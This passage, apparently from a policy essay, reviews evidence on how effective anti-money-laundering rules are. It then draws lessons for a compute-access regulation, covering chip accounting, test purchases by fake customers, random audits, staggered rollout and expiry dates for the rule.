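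| $3 billion worldwide | $1.3 trillion, transnational organized crime only | 0.23 percent |
| €4.1 billion in the EU | €500 billion, 3.6 percent of EU output | 0.8 percent |
| €4.1 billion in the EU | €139 billion, main criminal markets | 2.9 percent |

The highest figure is more than 40 times the lowest. The EU figures are somewhat too high because courts do not confiscate everything that police seize. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* quotes Europol as putting confiscation at about 2 percent.

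The ratio of compliance costs to money seized is just as unstable. If the rest of the world seized about as much as the EU, the yearly total would be around $9 billion. LexisNexis's 2023 estimate of worldwide compliance costs, $206.1 billion, would then come to about $23 for each dollar seized. If LexisNexis overstates costs threefold, as GAO's figures suggest it may for American banks, the figure falls to about $8.

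Pol acknowledges that the data are poor and the findings cannot be definitive. His broad conclusion still holds, since criminals keep at least 97 percent of their money in every row of the table and compliance costs more than it recovers. But little evidence supports the exact figures of 0.1 percent and $100. The calculation also attributes every recovery to AML rules, including cash that police happened to find in a car.

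### Why evaluators have so little to work with

In *Chasing Dirty Money* (2004), Peter Reuter and Edwin Truman looked for changes that AML rules ought to cause, such as fewer serious crimes or higher fees for laundering, and found too little data to judge either.

Michael Levi, Reuter and Terence Halliday reached a similar conclusion in 2018, after studying FATF's country evaluations and five national risk assessments. They found no credible estimate of how much money criminals launder, worldwide or in any country, or of most of the harms that AML rules are meant to prevent. FATF had tried to produce a documented estimate between 1996 and 2000, but it could not settle what to count or find reliable data. Levi and his coauthors also report, from a private conversation, that the people who designed FATF's 2002 recommendations were told to ignore the system's costs.

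Evaluators did not always use the data they had. The 2015 American risk assessment relied on UN figures for drug revenue, although the White House drug office had sponsored better ones. Evaluators also used the number of reports of suspicious activity as a guide to how much laundering a country had, although that number may only reflect how readily its banks file them.

Levi, Reuter and Halliday would stop trying to estimate the total amount laundered. They argue that governments mainly want the rules to reduce the crimes that produce the money, rather than laundering itself. They recommend combining better data on those crimes with systematically gathered expert judgment, as Britain and Canada had begun to do. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, used several other approaches and also found the system expensive and apparently far from effective, though they stressed that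 effectiveness is hard to measure.

### Studies that compare places

Researchers can learn about the effect of a rule without knowing the total amount laundered if the rule affects some places more than others. They compare how each group changed:

effect = change in the more exposed places − change in the less exposed places

Comparing the changes in the two groups removes the effect of anything that affects both equally, such as a recession. The comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

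In *Drug money and bank lending*, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams (2026) studied a 2008 Colombian rule that required banks to set up systems for managing laundering risk. In an earlier draft, Slutzky and colleagues measured each municipality's exposure by how much cocaine police had confiscated there before the rule. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, deposits grew 1.2 percentage points more slowly after the rule, a difference of about an eighth of the earlier average growth rate. The slowdown became noticeable only after 18 months, when prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases. This timing suggests that enforcement mattered more than the text of the rule.

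Banks that had relied on deposits from drug-trafficking areas then lent less in places with little or no trafficking. Sales fell more at small firms that borrowed from those banks. A one standard deviation increase in a firm's exposure through its lenders was associated with a 9.3 percent larger fall in sales.

The Colombian study is probably the best evidence that AML rules can keep criminal money out of banks, but it does not show that traffickers earned less. They may have kept more cash or used other channels. Colombia's estimated cocaine output rose by 31 percent in 2017, though many other things affect that figure.

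*The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) looked directly at crime in the United States after enforcement tightened in late 2012, around the time of HSBC's settlement. It compared counties that the government had designated as centers of drug trafficking with other counties from 2010 to 2016. Small banks withdrew from the drug-trafficking counties and large banks expanded there, while total lending did not change significantly. Crime rates in FBI records, which cover offenses such as murder, robbery and theft, did not change noticeably.

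Ağca and colleagues also checked whether dirty money had moved from banks into restaurants, bars and other cash-heavy businesses. Activity in these businesses shrank in the drug-trafficking counties, which counts against that explanation. House prices rose in those counties, which could mean traffickers were hiding money in property, but prices rose most in the poorer neighborhoods, where the researchers think better access to credit is the more likely cause.

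There are three reasons to be cautious about the crime result. Enforcement tightened everywhere, so the comparison would miss a fall in crime that was equal across the country. A trafficking group can also launder its money far from where it sells drugs. Finally, robbery and theft are poor measures of trafficking.

The widest study, *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025), compared countries that FATF had evaluated with similar countries whose turn had not come. FATF sets the order of its evaluations at the start of each round, mostly following the previous round's order, so a country's turn has little to do with its current crime or trade. More than 85 percent of the improvement in countries' compliance came in the three years after an evaluation, so the timing works almost like an experiment.

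Evaluated countries detected 31 percent more money laundering cases. Fracassi and his coauthors found no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption or fraud in the following four years. Trade fell by 3.7 percent, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1 percent.

The increase in detected cases shows that governments worked harder, though a government also has a reason to find more cases when evaluators are about to count them. Fracassi and colleagues warn that the lack of change in recorded crime does not prove that AML rules fail. Crime data are noisy, and four years may be too short to show an effect. Stricter rules could also deter some crimes while helping police find others, which would leave the recorded number unchanged.

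### What seizure rates miss

A seizure rate cannot measure deterrence. Suppose criminals in a country earn $100 billion a year and police seize 1 percent of it. A new rule persuades some of them to stop, so their earnings fall to $80 billion, and police still seize 1 percent. The rule has removed $20 billion in criminal earnings without changing the seizure rate. IFC Review's *A look at 20 years of anti-money laundering* makes a similar point about convictions, since a high number may mean that police are catching many launderers or that the country has many to catch.

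AML rules may also work like a tax on crime by raising the fee that launderers charge. This effect has a limit, because criminals can spend some of their money without laundering it, a possibility included in the model of Haak (2025), in *To Launder or Not to Launder*. A simple version of the criminal's choice is:

value of a criminal dollar = the larger of (1 − launderer's fee) and (what the dollar is worth unlaundered)

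Suppose a dollar of unlaundered cash is worth 70 cents to a criminal. Raising the laundering fee from 10 to 20 percent lowers the value of each dollar from 90 to 80 cents, which makes crime less attractive. Once the fee passes 30 percent, the criminal is better off keeping the cash unlaundered, so raising the fee further doesn't deter more crime.

Nobody systematically collects data on these fees, and they can be misleading. American officials say that Chinese underground brokers have undercut older launderers. The brokers earn a second profit by selling the dollars to people who want to evade China's currency controls, so fees can fall even while banks are getting stricter. i-aml's *Tackling Europe’s underground laundering networks* quotes a Europol official who credits stricter banks with pushing criminals into underground channels. That may well be true, but if those channels can handle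 large sums cheaply, the rules have mostly moved the laundering elsewhere.

Defenders have firmer evidence that investigators use bank reports in cases that began in other ways, many of which may add nothing to seizure totals. Each claim in AML's defense needs its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The rules keep criminal money out of banks | Deposits fall in places with a lot of crime after rules tighten | Colombia's deposits |
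| The rules deter crime | Victim surveys or drug-market data improve more where rules tighten first | The American and international studies found no effect but could not rule one out |
| The rules make laundering expensive | Fees in court cases and undercover deals rise more where banks get stricter | Scattered reports |
| The records help solve other crimes | Investigators log which cases would have failed without a report | Surveys and counts of searches |

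### What is easier and harder to measure for computing power

A compute regulator would have a much better estimate of the total it is trying to track than a bank regulator has, because a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and know how many they have sold. It could therefore calculate what share of those chips it can account for. Suppose sellers have shipped a million H100s to a region and inspectors can trace 960,000, or 96 percent. The missing 40,000 could still form about 53 clusters at the threshold of the November 2026 remote-access rule. Some of the missing chips will have broken or be in storage, so operators would have to record the chips they scrap.

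The regulator could also detect some of its own failures. When a developer releases a powerful new model, the regulator can check whether any provider reported a training run large enough to produce it. If none did, the developer either used its own chips or got past the checks. A bank regulator seldom gets such a clear sign that it missed something. This method does not work for models that developers keep secret, which may be the most worrying ones.

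The disasters that a compute rule is supposed to prevent are much harder to count, because they are rare. If they happen independently at a steady average rate:

chance of no disaster = e^(−yearly rate × years)

Suppose misuse of rented chips would cause one disaster every ten years on average, and a rule halves that rate. The chance of five years with no disaster is 61 percent without the rule and 78 percent with it, so five years with no disaster would be very weak evidence that the rule worked.

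Nobody appears to have published a baseline either, showing how many customers rented more than the November threshold before the rule appeared. The rule has already changed what companies do, but providers still have recent bills, and Commerce could ask them now to keep these for later study. The baseline should include developers' own chips and foreign data centers wherever possible. Otherwise a customer that switches to either will look like one that the rule deterred.

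### Measures to fix before a rule starts

A regulator cannot wait for disasters to show whether the checks work, so it has to test them. It could send testers to ask for large clusters on behalf of companies with false or hidden owners. *Global Shell Games* used a similar method, with requests for anonymous companies. Testers would stop before the provider delivered any chips, since renting 800 chips costs about $1,600 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. The law would have to protect testers from the penalties for false statements.

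Providers have few large customers and would soon notice a stream of odd inquiries, so one test per provider each year may be the practical limit. If 8 of 40 providers failed, the estimated failure rate would be 20 percent, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Combining three years of similar results would reduce the margin to about 7 points.

Auditors should also examine a random sample of customers whom nobody has reported, because the reports can show how many innocent customers a provider flags but not how many dangerous ones it misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 large customers, the checks left about 9,800 unflagged. If auditors examined 300 of these and found nobody of concern, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 98 of the 9,800, or 1 percent, were of concern. Lowering that limit to ten customers would take about 2,900 audits.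 Random audits are much better at measuring common failures, such as files with an untraced owner. If 60 of the 300 files had this problem, auditors could estimate the failure rate at 20 percent, give or take about 5 percentage points.

From the first day, each report to the government should have its own number, and the agency should record who opened it, whether it led to an inquiry and whether the inquiry found anything. Investigators should update the last entry after two years, because some reports become useful late.

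A staggered start would allow the kind of comparison that FATF's timetable made possible by accident. Commerce could choose half of the providers by lottery to begin six months before the others. Some customers might move to the providers that start later, which would spoil a simple comparison of the two groups, but counting them would show how many customers leave to avoid being identified.

The reporting duty should expire after about five years unless Congress renews it. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act and then repeatedly extended them, so the law should also define failure in advance. For example, the rule could count as failing if more than a tenth of test purchases succeed or if fewer than one report in 20 leads to an inquiry. GAO could publish the results a year before the duty expires, giving Congress time to repair the rule or let it lapse.
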